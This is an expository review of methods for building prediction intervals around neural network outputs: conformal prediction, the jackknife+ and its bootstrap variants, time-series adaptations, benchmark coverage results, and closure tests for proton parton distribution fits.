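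Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026), in *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, use this recipe for networks that predict whole functions, such as the response of a power system over time. They assume exchangeability only between complete curves, because points on the same curve depend on each other. Their guarantee is for the expected fraction of a new curve's points that fall inside the intervals, which is weaker than a guarantee that the intervals contain the entire curve.

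Scaling by the spread can make coverage less even. Suppose the errors are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 40 for every house, while the ensemble's spread is 5 for half of the houses and 20 for the others. Average coverage of 90% then requires q to be about 10.3. Houses with the small spread get a half-width of 51 and 80% coverage, while those with the large spread get a half-width of 205 and almost 100% coverage. A constant half-width of 66 would cover 90% in both groups. A deep ensemble also provides an estimate of the total standard deviation, including the noise, and dividing by that is safer.

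Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, separate noise from model uncertainty differently. They note that ordinary split conformal intervals can stay narrow where training data are sparse. Their method draws many plausible models from a Bayesian posterior and computes a lower and an upper limit from each. It discards the most extreme limits and uses the widest remaining range as an envelope. Split conformal calibration then moves both edges of the envelope by the same amount.

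For example, a typical model might give limits of 220 and 380, while the envelope runs from 200 to 410 and calibration adds 5 on each side. The final interval is 220 wide, of which 160 comes from noise, 50 from disagreement between models and 10 from calibration. The models could come from an ensemble instead of a posterior. The method discards fewer limits where data are sparse, which widens the envelope there. But the method still guarantees only average coverage, and a sparse region contributes few calibration points, so calibration cannot ensure that the envelope is wide enough there.

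Cabezas and colleagues also describe two closely related methods. Rossellini and colleagues (2024) widen conformal intervals according to how much an ensemble's quantile estimates disagree, and Cocheteux and colleagues (2025) scale them using Monte Carlo dropout.

### The jackknife+

Split conformal prediction needs only one training run, but it trains on less data, which can make the intervals wide. The jackknife+ uses every data point for both training and calibration. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, train a network f̂₋ᵢ without point i, for each of the n points, and record its error on that point, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|. The interval at x runs from

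the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ

to

the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

The older jackknife prediction interval uses the same errors but replaces every f̂₋ᵢ(x) with f̂(x), the prediction of a network trained on all the data. Neither interval uses the jackknife standard error from the first section, so neither multiplies the training variance by n.

The older jackknife interval has no coverage guarantee. Suppose a training algorithm works well with an odd number of data points but adds 1,000 to every prediction when the number is even. With 100 points, each f̂₋ᵢ trains on 99, so the errors Rᵢ are small. The final network trains on all 100, so its interval is about 1,000 too high. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage can be zero in such cases. The jackknife+ avoids this problem because it uses only the networks trained on 99 points.

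A milder version of this failure can occur in ordinary regression. Barber and colleagues simulated least squares with 100 data points and up to 200 inputs. With 100 inputs, where the fit is very unstable, nominal 90% jackknife intervals covered about 50% of new observations, while jackknife+ intervals covered close to 90%.

### Why the guarantee is 1 − 2α

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has average coverage of at least 1 − 2α if the training algorithm does not depend on the order of the data points. Random starting weights and random shuffling are acceptable, but the coverage is then also averaged over that randomness.

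The proof compares data points in pairs. With 99 training points and one new observation, there are 100 points in total. For each pair, a network is trained on the other 98 points, and its errors on the two are compared. At a nominal level of 90%, a point is called strange if it has the larger error in at least 90 of its 99 comparisons.

1. If the interval misses the new observation, that observation is strange. Suppose y lies above the upper limit, which is the 90th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. Then y − f̂₋ᵢ(x) is larger than Rᵢ for at least 90 training points, and the new point wins all of those comparisons. The same reasoning applies below the lower limit.
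2. At most 19 of the 100 points can be strange. If there are s strange points, they have s(s − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves. In each one, at least one strange point fails to win, and no strange point can fail to win more than nine times. So s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, which gives s ≤ 19.
3. Exchangeability makes every point equally likely to be strange, so the new one is strange with a probability of at most 19%.

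Coverage is therefore at least 81% in this example, and the same counting argument gives a lower bound of 1 − 2α in general. The factor of two appears because each comparison uses a different network, so point A can have a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A. In split conformal prediction, all errors come from one network and form a single ranking, so only ten of 100 points can be in the top tenth.

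A nominal 90% jackknife+ interval is thus guaranteed only 80% coverage, though it usually covers about 90%. Closing this gap requires further assumptions, because Barber and colleagues construct an example in which coverage is at most 1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n), or about 82% for a million data points.

Stability can bring the guarantee back towards 1 − α. Suppose that removing one training point changes the prediction at a new input by at most t, except with probability ν. Widening the jackknife+ interval by 2t on each side then gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν, even if the predictions are inaccurate. For example, a nearest-neighbour method that averages the outcomes of the five closest points has t = 0 and ν = 5/n, because only removing one of those five can change the prediction. The bound for a nominal 90% interval still exceeds 80% only when n is above 8,000.

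A network that starts from new random weights in every run can fail this stability condition even if no single data point has much effect, because its predictions differ between runs. Averaging several networks reduces those differences. When the condition holds, the older jackknife also has approximately correct coverage. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves that the two intervals are then asymptotically equivalent.

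### Reusing a bootstrap ensemble

Training n networks is rarely practical, and applying the jackknife+ to an ensemble of B networks would require Bn training runs. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) reduce this to B runs in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*. They train each network on a bootstrap sample and obtain f̂₋ᵢ by averaging the networks whose samples omit point i, about 37% of the ensemble. They then compute the errors Rᵢ and the interval with the jackknife+ formula.

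The method requires no extra training for someone who already has the ensemble, but each left-out average contains fewer networks than the full ensemble's average. In experiments with 40 training points, Kim and colleagues aimed for about 20 networks in each left-out average, which took about 55 networks in total with bootstrap samples of 40 points.

The theorem requires the number of networks, B, to be random because the proof of the jackknife+ depends on the n training points and the new observation being interchangeable. With a fixed B they are not, because none of the B bootstrap samples contains the new observation, while each training point is missing from only some of them.

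One can restore the symmetry by imagining that B̃ bootstrap samples are drawn from all n + 1 points and that every sample containing the new point is discarded. The remaining samples are ordinary bootstrap samples of the training data, and their number follows a binomial distribution with B̃ trials and success probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ᵐ, where m is the size of each sample. A user can draw this number first and train only that many networks. With B̃ = 100 and m = n = 1,000, it is 37 on average and usually between 27 and 46. When the number of networks is drawn this way, average coverage is at least 1 − 2α, where the average includes the randomness in that number.

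Kim and colleagues expect a fixed B to make little difference in practice, and they prove a separate bound for a fixed B. This bound is very loose. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, it requires about 26 million networks, even after widening the interval by 0.1 on each side and allowing 5 percentage points of lost coverage. A better choice of one constant in the proof reduces the number to about 10,000.

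Other variants trade computation against the strength of the guarantee. The table gives the computation each one needs and the coverage it guarantees at a nominal level of 90% with 1,000 data points.

| Method | Training runs | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% |
| Jackknife | 1,001 | None |
| Jackknife+ | 1,000 | 80% |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1,000 | 90% |
| CV+ with 10 folds | 10 | 78% |
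| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | One per ensemble member | 80% |
| Full conformal | One per new input and candidate outcome | 90% |

CV+ leaves out a tenth of the data at a time instead of a single point. Jackknife-minmax starts from the lowest and highest predictions from the leave-one-out models, and Barber and colleagues consider it too conservative in practice. Full conformal prediction adds the new input to the training data with a candidate outcome, retrains the network, and keeps the candidate if its residual is not unusually large. If the network fits all its training data exactly, every residual is zero, so the method keeps every candidate and the interval is infinite.

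### Approximating the left-out networks

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a network's weights would change if one removed a data point. They treat removal as lowering the point's weight in the average loss by 1/n and expand the result as a series. The first term uses the gradient of the point's loss and the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

For example, removing the value 149 from 100 numbers with a mean of 50 lowers the mean by exactly 1. The first-order term of the series gives a fall of 0.99, and the second-order term adds 0.0099.

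*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) uses this series to approximate every f̂₋ᵢ from a single trained network, then applies the jackknife+ formula. Its coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α holds only in the limit of infinitely many terms, but its experiments use two. In those experiments, nominal 90% intervals covered between 94% and 99.8% of held-out observations. The printed algorithm subtracts every term of the series, although the second-order term should have the opposite sign. In the example of the mean, this sign error would change the computed fall from 0.9999 to 0.9801.

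The theorem is stated for any model, but the series requires a smooth loss and an invertible H. Networks with surplus units violate the second requirement, which the older bootstrap theorems share. The series also applies only to refits that stay near the same minimum. Computing time grows with the number of data points times the number of weights, which Alaa and van der Schaar say limits the method to relatively small networks.

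Gao, Raskutti and Willet (2023), in *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees*, also train one network. They treat it as linear in its weights near their fitted values, which turns each left-out fit into a quick ridge regression. But the starting network was already trained on the point the fit is supposed to leave out.

Differential privacy limits how much the network can reveal about that point. During training, Gao and colleagues cap the size of each point's gradient and add random noise. Removing one data point can then multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ρ, apart from an extra probability δ. They prove that coverage is at least

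1 − 2α − 3√(2η + 2ρ + δ),

provided that one slightly widens the interval. Here η is the probability that the left-out prediction depends too strongly on whether the starting network saw the point.

With privacy parameters that Gao and colleagues suggest, such as ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the guarantee for a nominal 90% interval falls from 80% to about 37%, even with η = 0. Limiting the loss to 5 percentage points would require ρ to be below 0.00014, about a seventieth of the suggested value, and the noise in training grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ. Too much noise makes the network less accurate and its intervals wider. The formula explains little of the good coverage in their experiments.

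### No guarantee at a fixed input or for f

All of these guarantees concern average coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact pointwise guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. In its review of this work, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that if the inputs are continuous, any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial intervals.

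The reason resembles the argument behind Low's limit on adaptive intervals. Around any input x, there is a region so small that 1,000 training points will almost certainly miss it. The outcomes in that region could all equal 5, 5 million, or any other number, and the data would look the same. An interval with 90% coverage at x for every possible distribution must therefore contain each number about 90% of the time, which makes its expected length infinite.

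Intervals for the regression function face a similar obstacle. Compare two ways of generating outcomes of +1 and −1:

- f(x) is zero everywhere, and a fresh coin toss determines each outcome.
- The input range consists of a billion tiny cells. Someone tossed a coin once for each cell, and f equals the result throughout the cell, without any noise.

With 1,000 training points, the chance that two of them fall in the same cell is about one in 2,000, so the data almost never distinguish the two cases. In the noiseless case, f(x) equals the new observation. An interval that covers f(x) in both cases must therefore be nearly as wide as a prediction interval, and more data cannot shrink it as long as f may have even smaller cells. This argument no longer applies if the same inputs occur many times, because averaging their outcomes then reveals f.

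*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves a formal version of this result for the median outcome at x and concludes that estimating the median is as hard as prediction. Conversely, a 95% prediction interval contains the median with at least 90% average coverage. When an interval misses the median, a new observation falls outside it, on the median's side, at least half the time. An interval that missed the median more than 10% of the time would therefore miss new observations more than 5% of the time. However, the prediction interval stays as wide as the noise requires, even when it is used only to cover the median.

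### When the data are not exchangeable

A shift in the data after calibration invalidates the guarantee. Suppose prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 40, so a calibrated 90% interval has a half-width of 66. If all prices then rise by 40, coverage falls to 74%. If the standard deviation doubles instead, coverage falls to 59%.

A change in the inputs alone can have the same effect. In the earlier example with scaled intervals, coverage was 80% for houses with a small ensemble spread and almost 100% for the others. If all future houses have a small spread, average coverage falls to 80%, even though prices depend on the inputs as before. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the calibration points can correct for such a change, but the user must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

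Time series are rarely exchangeable to begin with. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, adapt the jackknife+-after-bootstrap to them in a method called EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals:

1. Train B networks on bootstrap samples of the first T observations. Xu and Xie recommend 20 to 50.
2. For each observation, average the networks that did not train on it, and record the signed residual.
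3. Predict the next outcome by averaging the left-out ensembles' predictions. Add the lower and upper quantiles of the T residuals to this prediction to obtain the interval, choosing the pair of quantiles that makes it shortest.
4. When new outcomes arrive, add their residuals and drop the oldest ones. Do not retrain the networks.

Without exchangeability, the guarantee again depends on the network. Xu and Xie assume that y = f(x) + ε, where the noise has the same distribution at every time and input. Let e be a bound on the network's error at the new input and on its root-mean-square error over the training data. If the noise terms are independent, coverage at the new input differs from the nominal level by at most

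12√(log(16T) / T) + 4(L + 1)(e^(2/3) + e),

where L bounds the density of the noise. This is a pointwise result, which does not contradict the impossibility theorems because it assumes that the noise is the same everywhere and that the network is accurate.

The bound is far too loose for practical use. With T = 1,000, its first term is 1.18, which places no limit on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 950,000 observations, or more than a century of hourly data, even if the network reproduces f exactly. Xu and Xie also prove versions for noise whose dependence fades quickly enough over time. In their simulations, coverage was close to the nominal 95% even with small training sets.

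In a slowly changing series, the left-out residuals may also be smaller than the errors in real forecasts, because near-duplicates of each left-out observation stay in the bootstrap sample, as with the molecular snapshots in the first section. EnbPI corrects this only gradually, as residuals from actual forecasts enter the window.

Another major limitation, identified in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), is that EnbPI uses the same interval width for all inputs at any given time. EnbPI also ignores information in the latest errors. Suppose each error equals 0.6 times the previous one plus standard normal noise. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.25, so a 95% interval based on them has a half-width of 2.45. But after an error of +2.5, the next error averages +1.5, and the interval covers the outcome only 83% of the time. Xu and Xie's later method,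 from *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), predicts the quantiles of the next residual from recent ones. EnbPI is still used as a standard method. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), for example, uses it with 30 bootstrap models.

The sliding window cannot correct a network that no longer describes the series. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) explains that a short window can restore coverage after a large change, but the intervals may become very wide because the outdated network makes large errors. A short window also makes the endpoints erratic, because with only 20 residuals, a 95% interval depends almost entirely on the largest and smallest.

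## Benchmarks on held-out data

In most tests on real data, researchers split a data set at random, train on one part, and measure the fraction of the remaining observations that fall inside their prediction intervals. This fraction estimates average coverage on data like the training data, but it gives little information about coverage at a fixed input, because most inputs occur only once.

Average coverage on held-out data can be correct even when intervals cover too often at some inputs and too rarely at others. Suppose a network's house price predictions have normal errors with a standard deviation of $20,000 for half of all houses and $50,000 for the other half. A nominal 90% interval of ±$64,000 then contains almost 100% of the prices in the first group and 80% in the second, which averages to 90%. With 2,000 held-out houses, the measured coverage would usually be within 1.3 percentage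 points of 90%, so it would not reveal the problem. Measuring coverage separately in each group would, but this requires knowing how to divide the houses.

### Ensembles on random splits

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven data sets, with targets ranging from the strength of concrete to the remaining life of jet engines. On random splits, the 95% prediction intervals of a five-network deep ensemble contained 96% of observations on average and at least 92% on every data set. Monte Carlo dropout did equally well when its networks also estimated the noise variance. The conformal methods covered more than 94% of observations on every data set, while boosted trees trained to predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles averaged only 81%.

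These results are much better than those of an earlier benchmark. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on nine regression data sets, with 20 splits of each. The table shows its results averaged over the data sets, with interval widths in standard deviations of the outcome. Variational inference, in the third and fourth rows, learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

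| Method | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 90–96% | 2.23 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89–100% | 1.86 |
| Variational inference, all layers | 96% | 91–98% | 1.55 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 96% | 86–99% | 1.29 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 63% | 39–92% | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, all layers | 60% | 36–92% | 0.81 |
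| Monte Carlo dropout, last layer only | 18% | 9–27% | 0.19 |

Kompa and colleagues conclude that ensembles and dropout are overconfident, but the intervals they tested leave out the noise, which a prediction interval must include. Their ensemble interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the predictions of 40 ordinary networks, and their dropout intervals use the quantiles of 200 predictions.

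On the power-plant data, the Gaussian process's intervals had 96% coverage and an average width of 0.98, which implies errors with a standard deviation of about 0.24 if they are normal. The ensemble's intervals had an average width of 0.25. If its errors were the same size, intervals that narrow would cover 40% of observations, which matches the measured coverage. Narrow intervals could therefore explain the low coverage, even if the ensemble's predictions were no worse than the Gaussian process's.

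The two benchmarks share five sources of data: concrete, building energy, power plants, ship propulsion and yachts. On these, coverage ranged from 40% to 92% for the ensemble of Kompa and colleagues and was at least 92% for the deep ensemble of Lawal and colleagues. The comparison is not exact, because Lawal and colleagues restricted their random splits to part of each data set's input range and tuned their networks differently. Still, the most obvious reason for the gap is the noise term missing from the ensemble of Kompa and colleagues, which affects dropout in the same way.

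Good coverage is also weak evidence that an interval is useful. In the table, linear regression had coverage close to 95%, but its intervals were 73% wider than those from last-layer variational inference. Lawal and colleagues combine coverage and width in the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the observation. On random splits they detected no consistent difference between methods in this score, although a test on seven data sets has little power.

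### How network design affects coverage

*Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) compares 20 bootstrap and conformal algorithms on 11 data sets. Ten are tables of numbers with 308 to 515,345 rows. The eleventh contains images of handwritten digits, and the network has to predict each digit's angle of rotation.

Their first step examined network design. For each of the ten tables, they built 54 architectures from three activation functions, one to three hidden layers, and six layer sizes between 5 and 100 units. With each architecture they constructed 95% intervals by split conformal prediction and by a "pivot" bootstrap, which trains 1,000 networks on pairs-bootstrap samples and reports

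average prediction ± 1.96√(variance of the networks' predictions + estimated noise variance).

The coverage of the pivot bootstrap depended on the architecture. In a typical data set, most of the effects Contarino and colleagues tested were statistically significant, including interactions between design choices. Split conformal coverage stayed near 95% throughout, as expected from a guarantee that applies to any network. Architecture still affected the width of both kinds of interval. Better-fitting networks generally gave narrower intervals, but the most accurate network for a data set never gave the narrowest intervals with valid coverage.

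The pivot formula may explain why architecture matters. Contarino and colleagues estimate the noise variance from each network's squared errors on the points left out of its resample. Those errors already include the network's own error, so when the formula adds the variance of the predictions, it counts that variance twice. Heskes avoids this by subtracting that variance from the squared residuals.

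Suppose the noise variance is 1, the refitted networks vary around their average with a variance of 1, and the average itself has an error variance of 0.64. A new observation then differs from the average prediction with a variance of 1.64. The left-out errors of single networks have a variance of 1 + 0.64 + 1 = 2.64, and adding the variance between networks again gives 3.64. A nominal 95% interval based on this total would cover more than 99% of new observations. The excess depends on the ratio of network error to noise, which changes with the architecture.

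### Twenty algorithms compared

In the second step, Contarino and colleagues chose for each data set the architecture with the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage did not differ significantly from 95%. They ran all 20 algorithms with that architecture on 100 randomly chosen test observations, and repeated this ten times.

They ended up recommending cross-conformal prediction, a compromise between split and full conformal prediction. It divides the data into K folds and trains K networks, each without one fold. To decide whether a candidate outcome belongs in the interval at x, it computes, for each network, the share of errors on the left-out fold that exceed the candidate's distance from the network's prediction. The candidate stays in the interval if these K shares average at least 5%. Bootstrap conformal prediction does the same, but trains each network on a bootstrap sample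 and uses the errors on the points that sample leaves out.

The table averages the results over the 11 data sets. A relative width of 1 would mean that a method had the narrowest intervals of all 20 algorithms on every data set.

| Method | Networks trained | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot bootstrap | 1,000 | 98% | 95–100% | 1.33 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1,000 | 98% | 95–100% | 1.27 |
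| Bootstrap conformal | 20 | 97% | 94–100% | 1.22 |
| Cross-conformal, 20 folds | 20 | 97% | 94–100% | 1.13 |
| Cross-conformal, 5 folds | 5 | 96% | 94–99% | 1.15 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 95% | 94–96% | 1.16 |
| Split conformal | 1 | 95% | 92–96% | 1.39 |

With 20 folds, cross-conformal intervals were about 15% narrower than pivot-bootstrap intervals and required 2% as many training runs. Five folds worked nearly as well. Split conformal prediction required the least computation, but it trained its network on only half of the data, and its results varied a lot between trials. On the building-energy data, its average interval width was 3.48 (standard error 0.89), compared with 2.16 (standard error 0.06) for 20-fold cross-conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction had coverage closest to 95%, but it needed 100 training runs for each test observation.

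These results are good evidence for cross-conformal prediction over split conformal prediction, but weaker evidence against bootstraps in general. The percentile version adds a randomly chosen left-out error to each network's prediction, so it counts the networks' variation twice, as the pivot version does. The choice of architecture may also have helped the conformal methods, since it was the one that worked best with split conformal prediction for 10 of the 11 data sets.

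Contarino and colleagues also replaced absolute errors with an estimate of the errors' density, which allows asymmetric intervals. This made conformal intervals 5.8% narrower on average, but on the concrete data the coverage of 20-fold cross-conformal intervals fell from 96% to 89%.

Their results for Boston house prices show errors cancelling in real data. The two conformal methods they examined covered 94% and 97% of homes away from the Charles River, but only 79% and 86% of homes beside it. (Their text and table disagree about which method covered 79% and which covered 86%.) The wider pivot-bootstrap intervals covered 99% and 95%. Only 81 of the 1,000 test observations were beside the river, so they hardly affected average coverage. The data set has only 506 rows, so some of the 81 may be repeats, and the exact percentages are uncertain.

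### Rescaling the spread

If an ensemble's spread is consistently too small or too large, held-out errors can show by how much. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, use them to correct the standard deviation of a bootstrap ensemble:

1. Run five-fold cross-validation four times on the training data. For every left-out point, record the residual R and the standard deviation s of the ensemble's predictions.
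2. Find the numbers a and b that minimise the sum, over all these points, of log(as + b)² + R²/(as + b)².
3. For a new input, report as + b as the standard deviation of the prediction error.

Step 2 fits only two numbers, using the same criterion that trains the members of a deep ensemble. Palmer and colleagues then check the result on test data not used in the fit. If the corrected standard deviations are right and the model is unbiased, the ratios of residuals to standard deviations should look like draws from a standard normal distribution.

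Rescaling corrected both intervals that were too narrow and intervals that were too wide. On a data set of 408 calculated energies for the diffusion of impurities in metals, the ratios of error to predicted standard deviation for an ensemble of Gaussian processes had a standard deviation of 2.18 before rescaling and 0.96 after. If the errors were normal, nominal 95% intervals would have covered 63% of observations before rescaling and 96% after. For a random forest on the same data, the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.71, so under the same assumption its intervals would have covered over 99% of observations. Rescaling raised that standard deviation to 0.98.

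Palmer and colleagues tested only one neural network ensemble, which had 25 small networks, and only on the diffusion data. Rescaling worked well wherever there were enough points to judge, but they consider 25 networks probably too few for stable values of a and b. More recent support comes from *uncertainty calibration in molecular machine learning* (2026), a benchmark on QM9 and WS22, two collections of calculated molecular properties. The raw uncertainties were systematically wrong for both deep ensembles and evidential regression, in which a single network also estimates its own uncertainty. Simple corrections after training fixed both. In a test that simulated choosing new molecules for computationally intensive calculations, calibration reduced the number of selected training points by more than 20%.

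Rescaling can also account for the noise that a bootstrap spread leaves out, because the residuals contain it. Palmer and colleagues added noise to simulated data with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 times that of the original outcomes. For random forests, the fitted b was 0.11, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.41, so b acts as a minimum standard deviation close to the noise level. Because the corrected value includes this noise, it suits a prediction interval, not a confidence interval. In the house-price example from the first section, rescaling would move the standard deviation towards 41, the total for a new price, rather than 10, the standard error for f(x).

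### Why two numbers cannot correct every input

The same a and b apply everywhere, so two inputs with the same spread get the same interval width. Suppose an ensemble's spread is 10 for all houses, but its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 for half of them and 20 for the rest. The best single standard deviation to use for all houses is √((10² + 20²)/2), or 15.8. Nominal 95% intervals then cover 99.8% of prices in the first group and 88% in the second.

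The checks on the result would look good. Average coverage is about 94%, and the ratios of residuals to estimated standard deviations have a standard deviation of exactly 1. Palmer and colleagues also group predictions by estimated standard deviation and compare it with the typical residual in each group. That comparison would show no problem because all the houses fall in the same group, and it can't detect errors that vary among inputs with the same estimated standard deviation.

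When all members of an ensemble share a bias, such as a flattened peak, their spread often does not reflect the resulting errors. The residuals at the peak increase a or b, which widens the intervals at every input but still leaves them too narrow at the peak. Palmer and colleagues expected their method to do worse for linear ridge regression, whose errors come mainly from bias. After rescaling, the ratios had a standard deviation close to 1, but the typical residual rose by only 0.6 when the estimated standard deviation rose by 1, so the method still misjudged how error varied between inputs.

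A more flexible correction could use the inputs as well as the spread. It would need enough held-out data near each input to estimate the local error, and it would still correct only the average coverage over small regions, not the coverage at a point.

### Data unlike the training data

A random split also makes the test data resemble the training data. Lawal and colleagues therefore added two harder tests. In the milder one, they usually chose a physical variable, such as air temperature, and made rows with high values less likely to enter the training set. A row one standard deviation above the average had an 18% chance of entering it, and a row one standard deviation below had an 82% chance. In the other, they trained on one range or regime and tested on another, such as training on concrete up to 28 days old and predicting the strength of older concrete.

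The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the seven data sets. The fourth column averages the coverage in each data set's worst subgroup, and the last column gives the average interval width under the hard shift as a share of the outcome's range.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
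| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

Four methods that were indistinguishable on random splits differed in coverage by up to 27 percentage points under the hard shift. The conformal Gaussian process did best, partly because its intervals spanned two thirds of the outcome's range. Another method, weighted conformal prediction, can return an infinite interval when the calibration data are uninformative, and did so for 85% of inputs under the hard shift.

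Kompa and colleagues tested shifted data only in image classification, where a method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. An ensemble's nominal 95% sets contained the correct digit for 99.8% of ordinary images, but for only 52% of rotated ones on average.

Coverage can also fall in ordinary use. Lawal and colleagues trained networks to correct a cheap air-quality sensor using data from before December 2004. On held-out hours from that period, coverage was 93% to 97%. From December to March, the deep ensemble's monthly coverage was only 77% to 84%, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that it would drop.

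Coverage also depends on how the data are divided, even without such a change. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal intervals on randomly chosen readings instead of whole engines, coverage for new engines fell from 96% to 90%. The model had already trained on other readings from the calibration engines, so its calibration errors were too small.

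Under the hard shift, the deep ensemble still tended to give wider intervals where its errors were larger, but the intervals were not wide enough. The median rank correlation between interval width and absolute error across the data sets was 0.65. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling could restore average coverage if it were fitted to errors from the new conditions, but they did not test whether a rescaling fitted to the original data would help. Palmer and colleagues tested such a rescaling for their own method, on diffusion data from outside the training range, and found that it could not predict the size of the errors accurately.

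## Coverage tests in particle physics

Particle physicists need confidence intervals for functions that describe the inside of the proton. They publish error bars taken from the spread of a network ensemble. Held-out data cannot be used to check a confidence interval for f(x), so physicists test the coverage of these error bars by simulation.

### Why physicists fit the proton indirectly

A proton consists of quarks and gluons, together called partons. A parton distribution function (PDF), f(x), is roughly the probability density for one kind of parton to carry a fraction x of the proton's momentum. Predictions for the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons, depend on PDFs, so errors in the PDFs affect many of its measurements.

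Nobody can observe f(x) at a chosen x. When an electron hits a proton, theory predicts a collision rate of the form

T = Σₐ ∫ cₐ(x) fₐ(x) dx,

where a runs over the kinds of parton and theory supplies the weights cₐ(x). For collisions between two protons, the prediction contains products of two PDFs. Physicists have to work backwards from a few thousand measured rates to several continuous functions. As Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, explain, a finite data set cannot determine a function uniquely, so the answer depends partly on assumptions built into the fit.

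The NNPDF collaboration makes these fits with neural networks. Its current network takes x and log x as inputs, has hidden layers of 25 and 20 units, and returns eight functions. It has 763 weights, which are fitted to about 4,600 measurements. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021) reported uncertainties of 1–2% for almost all the PDFs where data exist. Depending on the parton and on x, these were 30% to more than 50% smaller than in the collaboration's previous release.

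### The replica method

NNPDF's error bars come from the following procedure:

1. Take the measured rates y₀ and their covariance matrix C, which contains the experimental errors and their correlations. An error in a detector's calibration, for example, shifts many measurements together.
2. Simulate a new data set y₀ + ε, where ε is normal noise with covariance C.
3. Train a network on the simulated data from a new random start. Choose the stopping point by the error on a part of the data that the network does not train on.
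4. Repeat, typically 100 times. The average of the networks, which physicists call replicas, is the prediction, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.

This is a parametric bootstrap, except that NNPDF simulates data around the measurements instead of the fitted values. For unpenalised linear least squares, this choice does not affect the spread of the refits. For example, if two measurements of the same quantity are 9 and 11, each with a standard error of 1, the fitted value is 10. Refits to data simulated around 9 and 11 have the same distribution as refits to data simulated around 10 and 10.

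With this choice, as with the pairs bootstrap, the replicas do not reveal the bias when a network flattens a peak, because their data contain the original peak. However, the noise level comes from the experiments rather than the network's residuals, so overfitting does not make the simulated noise too small.

### Closure tests

Physicists test coverage with closure tests. They choose a set of PDFs as the truth, calculate the rates it predicts, add noise with covariance C, and run the whole fitting procedure on the result. NNPDF has used such tests since the release described in *Closure testing the NNPDF3.0 methodology* (2014).

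*Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions* (2026) distinguishes several levels of the test. At level 0, the data have no noise, and the networks differ only in their random starts. Many functions fit such data equally well, so some spread remains. At level 1, all networks train on the same noisy data. At level 2, each network trains on its own replica of those data, as in a real fit. Measuring coverage requires repeating the level-2 test many times with fresh noise.

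The traditional summary is the bias-to-variance ratio, which *Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (2021) defines as

R = √(average bias / average variance).

"Bias" here is the squared distance between the average replica prediction and the truth in one simulated experiment. It includes error caused by noise in the data as well as the systematic error that statisticians call bias. "Variance" is the squared spread of the replicas. *Parton distribution functions* (2020) describes R as the ratio of observed to predicted uncertainty, so it should be 1. If the errors are normal and R is the same for every prediction, one-sigma intervals (one standard deviation on each side) contain the truth with probability 2Φ(1/R) − 1, which is 68% at R = 1, 73% at R = 0.9 and 38% at R = 2.

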